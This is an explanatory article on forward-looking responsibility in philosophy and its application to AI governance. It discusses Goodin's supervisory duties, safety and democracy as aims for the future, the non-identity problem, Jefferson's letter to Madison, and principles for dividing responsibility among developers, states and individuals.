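# Forward-looking responsibility for the future of AI development, safety and democracy

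## What does it mean to be responsible for something that has not happened yet?

Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about. Parents have it for their children's health, and a ship's captain has it for the safety of passengers on the next voyage. Philosophers also call it prospective responsibility and contrast it with backward-looking responsibility, which is being answerable, blameworthy or liable for something that has already happened. Most philosophical writing on responsibility concerns the backward-looking kind. In recent years a small group of scholars has applied the forward-looking kind to artificial intelligence (AI). They ask which of today's people, companies and governments must see to it that AI develops in a way that leaves later generations safe and able to govern themselves, rather than who should pay when a driverless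 car hits somebody.

### The senses of "responsible"

A lifeguard who starts work at nine in the morning, when nobody is in difficulty, takes on an obligation to see to it that the swimmers on her stretch of beach get home. This is her forward-looking responsibility, and it is not quite the same as the other things "responsibility" can mean. Suppose a swimmer drowns. A rip current may be responsible in the sense that it caused the death. The lifeguard was responsible for that stretch of beach in the sense that the roster gave her that role. An inquiry may ask her to explain what she did, and her obligation to answer is accountability. If she was asleep, she deserves blame. The town that runs the beach may have to compensate the family even if nobody there did wrong, which is liability. Her friends may protest that she has always been a responsible person, meaning responsibility as a virtue.

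*Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) distinguishes accountability, blame and liability, which are easily confused, with the example of a man who slaps the person he is talking to. He is accountable to her, so she may fairly ask him why he did it. If he has a condition that causes sudden seizures, his answer clears him of blame, but she was still right to ask. He may also still be liable, in that he ought to call a doctor if she is badly hurt.

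A person can also have an obligation without having a role that assigns it. Björnsson and Brülde's *Normative responsibilities* gives the example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning where there is no lifeguard. The passer-by did not cause the danger and has no official role there, but is responsible for saving the child because no one else can.

Van de Poel and Sand classify a responsibility as forward-looking or backward-looking by the standpoint from which it is judged, not by grammatical tense. A historian can ask whether the captain of the *Titanic* had a forward-looking responsibility for the passengers on the afternoon before the collision, and has to answer from the captain's position at that time. People can also ask today who would be to blame if an AI system caused a disaster in 2040. This question is backward-looking, although the disaster is in the future, because they answer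 it by imagining that the disaster has already happened.

The two kinds of responsibility are still connected. A captain who is responsible for the safety of the ship will have to answer for a wreck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* adds that disputes over blame often stem from disagreement about what someone should have been doing. People who regard euthanasia as murder and people who regard it as mercy will judge the same doctor differently even when they agree on every fact. Similarly, two people who agree about what an AI company did can disagree about its blame because they disagree about what it was supposed to do.

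### Seeing to it that X

Most later work builds on the account in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), by the political philosopher Robert Goodin. He writes a responsibility in the form "A ought to see to it that X", where A is an agent and X a state of affairs. In one of his examples, X is "the dog is fed". Goodin remarks that the passive voice matters because it leaves open who feeds the dog. A or B may fill the bowl, or the dog may eat from a neighbour's dustbin.

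It is not enough, however, that the dog ends up with a full belly. A must have seen to it, and for Goodin that requires at least three things:

1. A makes sure that some process is at work that will lead to X.
2. A checks now and then that the process is still running and doing what A expected of it.
3. A changes the process, or finds another, when it no longer looks likely to produce X.

Goodin calls these self-supervisory responsibilities rather than duties because they leave A free to decide how to check and what to change. They can be called "supervisory duties" for short if "duty" has its everyday meaning of something a person ought to do, rather than Goodin's stricter meaning of a specific act that a person must perform. An owner who goes away for a week meets the first of these duties by arranging for a neighbour to feed the dog, the second by telephoning on Tuesday to check, and the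 third by booking a kennel on hearing that the neighbour is in hospital.

A good outcome is poor evidence that anyone took responsibility for it. An owner who forgot about their dog might come home to find that it had fed itself on other people's rubbish. The dog was fed, but only by luck. Goodin would call this owner irresponsible, which he treats as a much more serious charge than having tried and failed to get the dog fed.

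A person can also be responsible for seeing to it that other people act in a certain way. A military commander has to make sure that the troops attack as instructed, and a police officer has to make sure that people don't commit crimes. Much of the responsibility for AI is of this kind, with managers responsible for what engineers build and regulators for what companies sell.

### To whom?

Goodin's formula leaves out the people to whom a responsibility is owed. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, included them in an earlier version of the definition: A is forward-looking responsible for X to B when A owes it to B to see to it that X.

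A model is the program at the core of a modern AI system. Its developers produce its behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. Training means adjusting a very large number of numerical settings until the program does well on large amounts of text and other data. Deploying a model means putting it into use. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Because a model's behaviour comes from training, its developers cannot tell what it will do just by looking at its design, so the second supervisory duty, checking, makes up a large part of the work.

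Suppose a frontier developer is about to release a model with a good command of biology, and is responsible to the public for making sure the model gives nobody serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer might train the model to refuse requests for such help and add a filter to block them. It might then pay outside testers to try to get past the filter, and monitor how people use the model after release. If the testers succeed, the developer repairs the filter or withdraws the model.

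Each letter can stand for other things, and much of the argument about AI is over what they should stand for. A could be the head of the company's safety team or a government ministry, which have very different powers. X could be as narrow as the absence of one kind of misuse in the coming year or as broad as a future in which AI is safe. B is whoever is entitled to complain. The same company may also owe it to its shareholders to see to it that the model sells, which can conflict with what it owes to others. If B includes people born in 2100, they cannot complain in time for it to matter.

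### Doing it oneself, and succeeding

Under this definition, A need not bring X about personally, as the neighbour with the dog food shows. A minister responsible for the safety of AI does not have to write any code, and a developer can leave the testing to an outside firm. But A must still supervise the work after handing it over. An executive who explains that a contractor was handling safety has identified the process for achieving it, but still has to show that someone at the company checked on the contractor.

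The other consequence is that A can discharge the responsibility even if X fails. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for carrying passengers safely. People expect the director to hire qualified drivers, have them instructed to drive safely, buy safe vehicles and have those vehicles inspected and maintained. They do not expect the director to prevent every accident. If a storm or a terrorist attack kills passengers despite these precautions, van de Poel and Sand think the director has fully discharged the responsibility.

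Goodin draws the line elsewhere. When X does not come about he is ready to conclude that A has failed to discharge the responsibility, though not that A was irresponsible. The possible cases are these:

| | X comes about | X does not come about |
|---|---|---|
| A carried out the supervisory duties | A has discharged the responsibility | For Goodin, A has not fully discharged it, but was not irresponsible. For van de Poel and Sand, A has discharged it if X would have come about in normal circumstances |
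| A neglected the supervisory duties | A was irresponsible and lucky | A was irresponsible, and X failed as well |

The difference is partly verbal, since nobody here wants to blame a careful director for a storm. Van de Poel and Sand's version suits a new technology better, because no company or government can guarantee how AI will turn out, and if only success could fulfil the responsibility, fulfilling it would depend largely on luck. Their version depends heavily on what counts as "normal circumstances". A bus company can judge this from long records of accidents, but the developer of a new kind of model has few or none. It is debatable whether a foreign government's theft of a model is more like the freak storm or the worn brake that an inspection should have caught. There is a separate dispute about how much foresight and control A must have for the responsibility to be fair at all.

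### Responsibilities and duties

Goodin distinguishes duties, which prescribe acts, from responsibilities, which prescribe results. For example, a developer that must publish test results before release has a duty. If it must see to it that the model does no serious harm, it has a responsibility and can choose how to meet it.

If a developer can keep a dangerous model from doing harm only by holding it back, the responsibility to prevent that harm amounts, for the time being, to a duty not to release the model. Goodin insists that a duty derived in this way is contingent. If somebody invents a reliable safeguard, the duty lapses, and the developer did nothing wrong by looking for one. If the duty were basic, as many people think the duty to keep a promise is, looking for a way out of it would seem like evasion.

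A person either does a duty or fails to do it, but can fulfil a responsibility to a greater or lesser extent. Goodin separates fixed targets, such as feeding a dog, from receding targets, which are ideals that people can approach but never fully reach. A safe and democratic future is surely a receding target, since no one will ever be able to declare it finished. It therefore makes sense to judge a government or a company by how much progress it has made towards that future, given its means.

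This leaves room for judgement, which is part of what people admire in those they call responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we do not usually describe a merely dutiful child as responsible, because the child obeys without working out for itself what it ought to do. But room for judgement also makes responsibility harder to check. An outsider can find out in an afternoon whether a company has published its test results, but finding out whether it used its discretion well may take years and access to its files. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to turn parts of a wide responsibility into specific duties. Even so, a company that performed every one of those duties would be irresponsible in Goodin's sense if it noticed that harm was coming and did nothing.

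Björnsson and Brülde doubt that any list of required acts or outcomes can capture what a responsibility is, and they cite Goodin among those whose accounts suggest such a list. Parents responsible for a child's health are not to blame for every illness. They may have been unable to prevent it, or the risk may have been too small to justify the expense. How closely they must watch the child also depends on the child's age and situation. Björnsson and Brülde argue that the requirement to care stays constant across these differences. By caring they mean being disposed to attend to information about how the child is doing and to treat the fact that some action would help as a reason to do it. This does not require warm feeling, so the unemotional Mr Spock of *Star Trek* could care more in this sense than a doting relative. Particular acts become obligatory when a person who cared as required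 would normally perform them.

This is closer to Goodin's view than it first appears, since his three supervisory duties already leave the means open, but it adds two things. First, responsibilities come in degrees, so a father who must choose between his child's health and returning a library book knows which to neglect. Second, they come with constraints. Parents who decline to steal medicine from another child have not failed to care about their own. Similarly, a company's conviction that it alone can build AI safely does not entitle it to deceive the regulator. Björnsson and Brülde extend their account to corporations and states, which is easier than the word "care" suggests. A firm has much of the required disposition if its staff look for signs of trouble and its managers will stop a release when any are found.

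A settled disposition of this kind is close to responsibility as a virtue, the sense philosophers have written least about. Other people seldom need to hold a responsible person to account, because she does it herself. So they entrust her with more, and she has more to answer for if something goes wrong. Many technology companies describe their work as "responsible AI", which claims this virtue. Evidence that a company had looked for failures and changed course when it found them would support the claim better than a clean record, which on Goodin's account would not be enough because it might be luck.

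### Theories that justify blame by its effects

Philosophers also use "forward-looking" for a family of theories about blame. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1961 that people merit blame and punishment only to the extent that these encourage better behaviour in future. Derk Pereboom denies that people have the free will needed to deserve blame in the basic sense, but he thinks a form of blame can still be worthwhile because it protects people, mends relationships and improves the wrongdoer's character. Manuel Vargas justifies the practice of praising and blaming because it helps people get better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them.

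All three start from something that has already gone wrong and look to the future for a reason to respond to it. The lifeguard at nine in the morning has done nothing yet, and her obligation does not depend on any theory of what would justify blaming her. Someone who thinks blame is purely a matter of desert can accept that she has this obligation, and so can someone who thinks nobody ever deserves blame.

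In *Towards a Genealogy of Forward-Looking Responsibility*, Alfano (2021) complains that these theories have mostly treated responsibility as a means of social control and neglected the point of view of the person who bears it. His own account covers both assigning responsibility and taking it on, and he connects these practices with the way people choose partners and plan together. His account fits the lifeguard well, because she took on her obligation by accepting a shift that somebody offered her.

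### How the idea reached AI

The word "responsibility" is newer than the problems philosophers now use it to discuss. It became established in modern European languages only towards the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about representative government. Early recorded uses in English include the *Federalist Papers* of 1787, which defended the proposed American constitution. A responsible government was one that answered to the people. The preoccupation with free will and individual guilt came mostly in the twentieth century, so asking about responsibility and democracy together is partly a return to the older subject.

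Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, did most to apply the idea of forward-looking responsibility to technology and the distant future. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology had extended the effects of human action so far that an ethics concerned only with neighbours and contemporaries was no longer enough. His models of responsibility were the parent, whose newborn has a claim on them simply because it is helpless, and the statesman. Later writers have applied his ideas to the ethics of invention. *Responsibility the first virtue of innovation* defends some of his basic ideas as a guide for innovators, but adds that an individual's conscience needs the support of a shared social morality.

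Goodin approached the subject differently, in a 1985 book about what people owe to those who are vulnerable to their actions. Murakami (2025), in *ロバート・グッディンの功利主義的責任論* ("Robert Goodin's utilitarian theory of responsibility"), argues that readers have tended to take up Goodin's idea of assigning responsibilities without its link to vulnerability, which Murakami restores. Murakami also explores whether the idea can be combined with the work of Iris Marion Young, the American political theorist who held that people whose actions help sustain an unjust structure share a responsibility to change it. Young's essays of the 2000s moved the discussion from single agents to large numbers of people, and in 2014 Peter French and Howard Wettstein edited a volume of papers on forward-looking collective responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005, revised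 2022) describes this collective form as a topic of growing interest. Forward-looking collective responsibility concerns what a group can be expected to do to remedy a harm and stop it from happening again, rather than whether the group is to blame.

The application to AI owes much to a project at Lund University in Sweden, which ran from July 2019 to June 2023 and was funded by the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation. Lund University lists two researchers, the political scientist Maria Hedlund and the philosopher Erik Persson. They set out to describe realistic ways of dividing responsibility for AI (who should do what, when and under which circumstances) and to compare the likely long-term effects of each. Lund University's *How will different distributions of responsibility affect the long-term development of Artificial Intelligence?* gives three criteria for the comparison: safety,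 democracy, and the promotion of AI development. One of the resulting papers, *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, examines the European Union's policy process and treats responsibility as a possible asset to its bearer as well as a burden. The latest, *Distribution of responsibility for AI development* (Hedlund and Persson, 2025), studies how experts with influence over AI think the responsibility should be shared. It keeps safety and democracy as criteria but drops the promotion of AI development.

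## Which future are people responsible for bringing about?

People need to know what future they are responsible for bringing about before they can divide up the responsibility for AI's future. Hedlund and Persson choose two aims, safety and democracy. They accept that peace, justice and well-being are also obvious candidates, but leave them out because people in the future may not want what people want today.

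### The case for safety and democracy

Hedlund and Persson start from the observation that values change. In 1800 hardly any European thought that women should vote, and people in 2150 may find today's attitudes to privacy or animals just as strange. They infer that people alive today should leave later generations able to decide for themselves which values to pursue. This requires making it probable that humans and other sentient beings (beings that can feel) have a future, which is the aim of safety, and that future people can decide which values to promote, which is the aim of democracy.

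Hedlund and Persson borrow an absolute concept of safety from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Something is safe in the absolute sense if it carries no risk of a given harm, and in the relative sense if the risk is low enough to tolerate. Hedlund and Persson apply the absolute concept to the survival of sentient biological life, including human beings. A hiring program that discriminates against women is therefore not unsafe in this sense, however unjust it is. They follow the American political scientist Robert Dahl in defining democracy as a system that gives all citizens the same rights and a real chance to settle their shared affairs. Citizens don't have a real chance if their government controls what they can read, even if the country holds elections.

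UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) set out a similar pair of aims a generation earlier. Under the declaration, people alive today should make every effort to ensure that later generations have full freedom to choose their political, economic and social systems, and should strive to perpetuate humankind.

The fact that values change does not show that people should never try to make them permanent. Opponents of slavery hoped to end it for good, and few people now think they should have left the question open for their grandchildren. Hedlund and Persson need a further premise to get from changing values to leaving the choice open, namely that people are entitled to decide for themselves how to live together. This premise is itself a value that some future people may reject.

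Aiming at democracy therefore imposes something on future people, but less than the alternatives do. A generation that inherits a democracy can vote for a king if it prefers one, but a generation that inherits a dictatorship with AI surveillance of every citizen cannot vote for democracy. But those who vote for a king also take the choice away from their own children. If the aim is that people in the future can always decide, each generation has to keep the choice open, even if it would prefer not to. In that case, democracy is the one value that Hedlund and Persson do want to pass on.

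On safety, Hedlund and Persson speak of making survival probable, presumably because nobody can make it certain, but they do not say how probable is enough. Survival is also a weak standard, since a world of miserable survivors would count as safe. The restriction to biological life leaves out conscious AI systems, if there are ever any. Safety and democracy are more plausible as minimum conditions for a good future than as a full description of one. UNESCO sets out a much longer list, including peace, healthy ecosystems and the preservation of cultural heritage, and at least some of these also widen the choices open to future people.

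### When safety and democracy conflict

Suppose a government decides that the most capable AI models are too dangerous for more than three companies to build. It licenses those three, keeps their research secret and has a small agency oversee them. This leaves fewer places from which a dangerous model could escape or be stolen, but it also gives three companies and one agency a great deal of power over everybody else, and the secrecy makes it hard for voters to judge how they use it.

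The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad, warns that leaving industry to define safety measures risks ceding democratic sovereignty. It wants democracies to set these measures themselves, without weakening them, through binding laws and treaties, and points out that medicine and nuclear power also needed governance to limit their dangers. This answers the worry about who writes the rules but only partly answers the worry about the three companies, because a parliament can lawfully vote to concentrate power.

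Democratic decisions can also undermine safety. Voters might understand that a new kind of model carries a small chance of catastrophe and choose to build it anyway, because they hope it will cure their parents' illnesses. Hedlund and Persson do not rank their two aims, so they do not say whether a responsible government should go along with that choice.

One argument for putting safety first is that extinction ends democracy too. But if safety always came first, a government could cancel elections whenever doing so made extinction very slightly less likely. Putting democracy first is also a problem, because although citizens have equal rights to decide on common matters, a vote to accept a risk of extinction would also gamble with the lives of people who have no vote. A majority may accept a risk for itself, but it is much less clear that it may accept one for everybody who comes later,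 so respect for democracy does not require treating such a vote as final. Who could legitimately represent the people without a vote is a separate problem.

### Other candidates for X

Many people think the most urgent task is to help those whom AI already harms. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) argues that the standard should be justice, and that people must be able to justify their actions to those affected. She draws on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, to describe the annotators who prepare data for AI systems, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia. They work very long hours on short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level. Her other examples include constant surveillance in warehouses, models trained on data in which some social groups hardly appear,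 and the growing control of a handful of corporations over public debate.

An annotator in Nairobi could fairly complain that a safe and democratic future in 2150 does nothing for her. Democracy as Dahl defines it would partly address her complaint, because someone who works fourteen hours a day for a subsistence wage has little real possibility of deciding on common matters. But she is not a citizen of the countries where the companies have their headquarters, so those countries could be model democracies and still ignore her. Justice for people affected now therefore covers something the other two aims leave out. It also has a practical advantage, because the people concerned can say what they want.

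Buddeberg is more willing than Hedlund and Persson to decide some things in advance. She thinks society should work out what it does not want AI to become, and she herself rules out AI systems that have rights or that people accept as genuine partners in discussion. She wants the law to slow AI development so that people do not lose control of it. Later generations might disagree with her about AI rights, but she requires anyone who draws such limits to defend them against reasoned objections, so the limits can be revised as long as the debate stays open.

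Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of our time. Its best-known defenders include the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Much of the argument for it rests on the number of people who might one day live. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives this century. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then save a billion lives in expectation. Hedlund and Persson also want humanity to survive, but they make no such calculations, and they treat democracy as important in its own right. For a longtermist who cares only about the total good, democracy matters only to the extent that it improves the long-run future. If a dictatorship were safer, this longtermist would have a reason to prefer it. Not all longtermists would accept that, and MacAskill has warned against letting any one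 set of values become permanent.

The remaining competing goal is fast innovation, which corresponds to the third criterion of the original Lund University project, promoting AI development. Buddeberg describes the European Union's AI Act as an attempt to balance innovation against fundamental rights. She regards innovation as mainly an economic norm, but concedes that the EU's treaties promote it, that freedom of science is itself a fundamental right, and that some people see economic competition as a safeguard for democracy and peace. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum denies that there has to be a conflict. Her lecture slides, *AI* (Dignum, 2025), present governance as a stepping stone for innovation, partly because responsible AI builds trust.

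Good rules probably help innovation in many cases, as safety inspections help airlines sell tickets, but they can't help in every case, because some rules work by holding a product back. The best argument for speed is that delay harms people. If AI would lead to a cure for a disease in 2031, and caution delays the cure until 2036, people die in between. This is a reason to value innovation for its benefits, so it doesn't support innovation that lacks such benefits. It also has to be weighed against harms that no later discovery could repair.

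### Would a worse future wrong anybody?

Except for justice for people affected now, all of these aims rest heavily on the interests of people who do not exist yet. This raises the non-identity problem, a philosophical puzzle that owes its standard form to the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. If their parents had conceived a month later, or perhaps a second later, a different child would have been born. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, large public decisions change when people conceive, and with whom, and so change who will exist. Parfit asked how many people could truly say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

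AI policy can have the same effect. Suppose that in 2027 a government chooses between a fast policy and a cautious one. The fast policy makes people slightly richer for about a century, but it leads to an AI surveillance system that by 2140 no government can dismantle. The cautious policy avoids this. Under each policy people take different jobs, move to different cities and meet different partners, so within a few generations the two populations have nobody in common. The figures below represent how well three people's lives go, where 0 is a life on the border of being worth living.

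| | Fast policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clara, aged five in 2027 | 75 | 70 |
| Rosa, born in 2120 | 40 | never exists |
| Ivan, born in 2120 | never exists | 80 |

The fast policy looks wrong because it makes life in the twenty-second century so much worse. But it is hard to say whom it wrongs. Clara is better off. Rosa has a poor life, but it is worth living, and under the cautious policy she would never have existed. Ivan would have done well under the cautious policy, but under the fast policy he never exists. According to what philosophers call the person-affecting intuition, a choice can be bad only if it is bad for someone. If that is right, the fast policy was not bad.

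How much a policy changes who will exist depends on the alternative it is compared with, as *Climate change, intergenerational justice, and the non-identity effect* argues for climate policy. Choosing between two slightly different rules for testing AI models might leave most births in the next few years unchanged, but choosing between a decade of very rapid automation and a decade of restraint would change many of them.

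This matters more for one version of forward-looking responsibility than for another. In van de Poel's version, A owes it *to B* to see to it that X. If the fast policy goes ahead, B would most naturally be Rosa, but she would have to complain that A made her life worse, which A did not do. Courts have met the same obstacle in "wrongful life" cases, in which a child with a serious genetic disorder sues over medical negligence but would never have been born without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most courts have felt forced to reject the child's claim.

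Goodin's version, in which A ought to see to it that X, does not have to refer to Rosa. X might be "people in 2140 can govern themselves", which would be false under the fast policy whoever those people are. Similarly, a lifeguard is responsible for whoever enters the water, even if she doesn't know their names. Unlike the people of 2140, though, her swimmers would exist whatever she did, and some of them would be worse off if she fell asleep. If the person-affecting intuition is right about all of morality, there would be no reason to care whether X came about. Goodin's version avoids this problem only if some reasons do not depend on making things better or worse for particular people.

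### Replies to the non-identity problem

A few philosophers accept the conclusion. David Boonin thinks choices like the fast policy are not wrong. He thinks they seem wrong because people confuse them with ordinary cases, in which a low quality of life is a sign that someone has become worse off. But philosophers who have thought about the distinction for decades still find such choices wrong.

The most direct reply is that some reasons are impersonal. On this view, it is better if Ivan lives with a well-being of 80 than if Rosa lives at 40, even though it is better for neither of them. Parfit said the same of a community that uses up its natural resources: the "great lowering of the quality of life" must count against its choice. It is hard to turn this into a general theory. The simplest theory adds up everyone's well-being, but it implies that a hundred billion people at 1 are better than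 a billion at 80, because the totals are 100 billion and 80 billion. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Using the average instead avoids it, but implies that it would be wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else were even happier.

Some philosophers therefore propose a more modest principle, that people should bring about the better-off person only when one person would replace another, as Ivan replaces Rosa. This principle handles the example without any view about how many people there should be, but it does not help with extinction, where nobody replaces anybody. Others combine impersonal reasons with person-affecting ones. That seems sensible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has yet explained in enough detail how to weigh the two.

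Another reply appeals to the rights of whoever comes to exist. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave, in return for $50,000. The child has a life worth living and would not have existed without the contract. What the couple did is still outrageous, and a natural explanation is that every child has a right not to be a slave. *Threshold Conceptions of Harm and Non-Identity* (2023) uses a threshold conception of harm to defend the idea that future individuals can have rights and can suffer harm. On this conception, an action harms people if it leaves them below some minimum, even if they would not otherwise have been better off. If the minimum includes a say in how one's country is run, the fast policy harms Rosa after all, and she can be B.

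The usual comparative idea of harm is still useful above the minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* discusses a combined notion, on which either kind of harm counts, and observes that it fits the way courts already award compensation. Human rights law may also need little change to cover future generations. The 2023 Maastricht Principles, a statement on the rights of future generations published by the human rights organisation GI-ESCR, point out that no human rights instrument limits rights to the present time.

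Relying on rights has two difficulties. First, if the minimum were 50 and the government chose a future at 60 over a future at 80, nobody could complain that their rights had been violated, although the loss would be large. Second, only people who exist at some time can have their rights violated. If AI killed everyone in 2060, it would violate the rights of the people it killed, but not of those who would otherwise have lived later, since they would never exist. Rights therefore support democracy much better than they support long-run survival, and the case for survival depends more on impersonal reasons.

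The last of the main replies avoids most of the metaphysics by pointing to people who are already alive. Clara exists under both policies, so we can compare her two lives in the usual way. David Heyd, who accepts the non-identity argument in full, makes a similar point with the example of someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. Even if burying the glass cannot wrong their own child, it can wrong a neighbour's child. In the worked example, Clara gains from the fast policy, so what the government owes her gives it no reason for caution. But if the surveillance system arrived in 2075, when she would be 53, it would make her life worse. Many of the dangers people fear from AI would arrive within the lifetimes of today's children, if they arrive at all. A company that ignores those dangers is failing children who are already alive, and the non-identity argument does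 not excuse it.

This reply works only for about the next century. Beyond that, the responsibility is easier to defend as one to see to it that some outcome X comes about. People who do come to exist could still complain about how they have to live, because they would have rights.

### Does the earth belong to the living?

An older objection to deciding things for later people does not depend on making anyone worse off. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has the right to bind another, and answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy what it produces without owning it. Jefferson reasoned that a man's land goes back to society when he dies, so he cannot burden it with debts that outlast him, and that a generation has no more right to do this than its members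 have. He thought generations relate to each other as independent nations do.

Jefferson then worked out how long a generation lasts. If everyone came of age on the same day at 21 and died together 34 years later, they could bind themselves for 34 years at first, 33 a year later, and so on. Real generations overlap, so he calculated when most of the adults alive at the time of a decision would have died. Using a French table of 23,994 deaths, he put this at 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19. He concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

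Jefferson also considered the reply that later generations are free because they can repeal any law they dislike. He thought this power was not enough. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way, so a bad law may survive long after most people want it gone.

Madison replied the following February in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He feared that a constitution with an expiry date would breed factions and might leave the country with no government for a time, and that nobody could plan ahead if property laws kept lapsing. He also argued that the living inherit the earth with obligations, because it comes with improvements the dead have made. Some debts, such as those a country takes on to repel an invasion, serve later people as well as the living. Others may mainly benefit later people, and he thought the existing debt of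 the United States was perhaps of this kind. Madison's main requirement was that the burdens a generation passes on should not exceed the benefits. He would still have liked the United States to adopt Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on the living, but he had little hope that it would.

Madison was probably right about laws. If every rule on AI lapsed automatically, companies could wait for the rules to expire. Nineteen years is also an odd interval for a technology that changes so quickly, and a parliament can revise most AI laws much sooner. Jefferson's argument is more convincing for decisions that no parliament can revise. If a developer publishes the files that make up a model, people can copy them, and a later law cannot retrieve the copies. His doubts about repeal also apply to AI. A future parliament might be legally free to switch off the AI system that runs its tax office,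 but it would struggle to do so if no official still knew how to do the work.

The principle also limits what the living may use up. *Generational Debt*, published by the museum at Monticello, Jefferson's former home, takes him to mean that people have a right only to what they can fairly use during their own lives. Rosa can appeal to this principle even though she would not exist without the fast policy. She can object that people who died before she was born decided how she would be governed and left her no way to change it.

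On this view, irreversible decisions can sometimes be justified. Madison's debts for repelling an invasion could not be undone either, and a successful effort to prevent an AI catastrophe might leave later people with burdens they never agreed to. But those who make such a decision need a better reason than that it suits them, and if an option that later people could undo would provide most of the benefit, they should choose it instead.

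## How should the responsibility be divided?

People who agree on the future they want from AI can still disagree about who is responsible for bringing it about. A distribution principle is a rule for deciding how much of a responsibility each party should carry. The principles that scholars apply to AI mostly come from older debates about poverty, factory labour and climate change.

Suppose a paint factory has dumped a drum of chemicals that is leaking into a village stream. The factory's customers got cheaper paint because it saved the cost of disposal. A nearby farmer had nothing to do with this, but she owns a tractor and protective clothing. The factory caused the problem, the customers gained from it, and the farmer could deal with it soonest. Maria Hedlund discusses principles based on each of these reasons in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI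 Regulation*.

### Contribution and benefit

Under the contribution principle, those who cause a bad outcome have to put it right. In climate policy, people call this "polluter pays". The principle seems fair, because if a factory dumps a drum of waste, nobody else should have to pay to move it. It also gives factories a reason not to dump waste.

With AI, it is often hard to say how much each actor contributed to a harm. Hedlund notes that many actors, from individual developers to the largest technology companies, have contributed to AI's harmful effects, some directly and some indirectly. Suppose a program for sorting job applications rejects too many women. One company trained the underlying model, another adapted it using old hiring records, and an employer followed its recommendations without checking them. The harm would not have happened without all three, so there is no obvious way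 to assign each a percentage. The principle also helps little with future harm, because a new company that has harmed nobody may build the world's most dangerous model in five years.

Under the benefit principle, those who gain from something that harms society are responsible for the harm, for example by paying to reduce it. This covers the paint customers, who did nothing wrong but are better off because of the dumping. Applying the principle requires estimating the gains, which Hedlund thinks is hard for past gains and harder still for future ones, because nobody can predict how the technology will develop. A developer may have enormous sales but no profit, while a student who passed his exams thanks to a free AI tutor has clearly gained. If gains of every size count, nearly everyone is responsible, including many people who can do nothing about the harm.

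### Position, capacity and cost

Under the position principle, those who are well placed to prevent or repair a harm should do so, whether or not they helped cause it. The argument for it is that the situation is serious and somebody has to act soon. The principle suits future harms better than the contribution principle because it can apply before anything has gone wrong. The European Commission reasoned this way in its 2020 white paper on AI, which proposed assigning each obligation to whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. The developer is best placed to deal with risks that arise while a system is being built.

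The farmer might object to giving up her Saturday for someone else's drum. Hedlund takes two replies from Iris Marion Young's work. One is that people in a position to help are usually part of the social structures that made the harm possible, so they have contributed to it a little. The other is that solidarity requires them to help. The farmer might accept the appeal to solidarity, but she would be right to reject the claim that she contributed. The objection is weaker for AI, because the company best placed to make a model safe is usually the one that built it.

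Capacity is a minimum requirement for having a forward-looking responsibility. An actor must be able to make moral judgements, have some freedom to act on them, and have efficacy, the ability to affect whether the outcome occurs. Many actors may meet this requirement, so capacity alone doesn't show which of them should act.

Responsibility should not always fall to the most capable agent, because another may be able to act with less sacrifice. The political philosopher David Miller distinguishes how effective an agent would be from how much the agent would have to give up. If the strongest swimmer on a beach has a weak heart, and the second strongest could reach a drowning child a few seconds later at no risk, the second strongest should go. Similarly, a safety test that would bankrupt a company of five people might cost a large developer less than a day's revenue. The weakness of this principle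 is that companies know their own costs better than anyone else and have an incentive to exaggerate them.

Hedlund applies several of these principles to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level. They mostly assign responsibility to computer scientists and AI developers, who have the necessary skills, created the technology that people are worried about, and might gain from AGI if they succeed. She doubts that technical expertise should settle the matter, because it is uncertain whether anyone could control AGI. She suggests that politicians should regulate threats to human existence, either by banning the development of AGI or by funding a safe version. She admits that a ban would be hard to enforce, and that developers who received none of the funding could carry on without regard for safety. Her discussion shows that the answer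 depends on what the responsibility is for, since the developers best placed to make a system safe may not be the right people to decide whether anyone should build it.

### Four principles from climate ethics

Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands*, ask how much of the responsibility falls on individuals, such as whether consumers should avoid applications that sell their data to questionable businesses, and whether citizens should find out if their police use biased AI and protest if they do. They apply five principles from the climate change debate: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. They consider individuals, companies and states in a single scheme, rather than first dividing the responsibility between types of actor. This is closer to how money and other resources move in practice, but it makes comparisons harder, since a consumer's needs have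 little in common with a state's.

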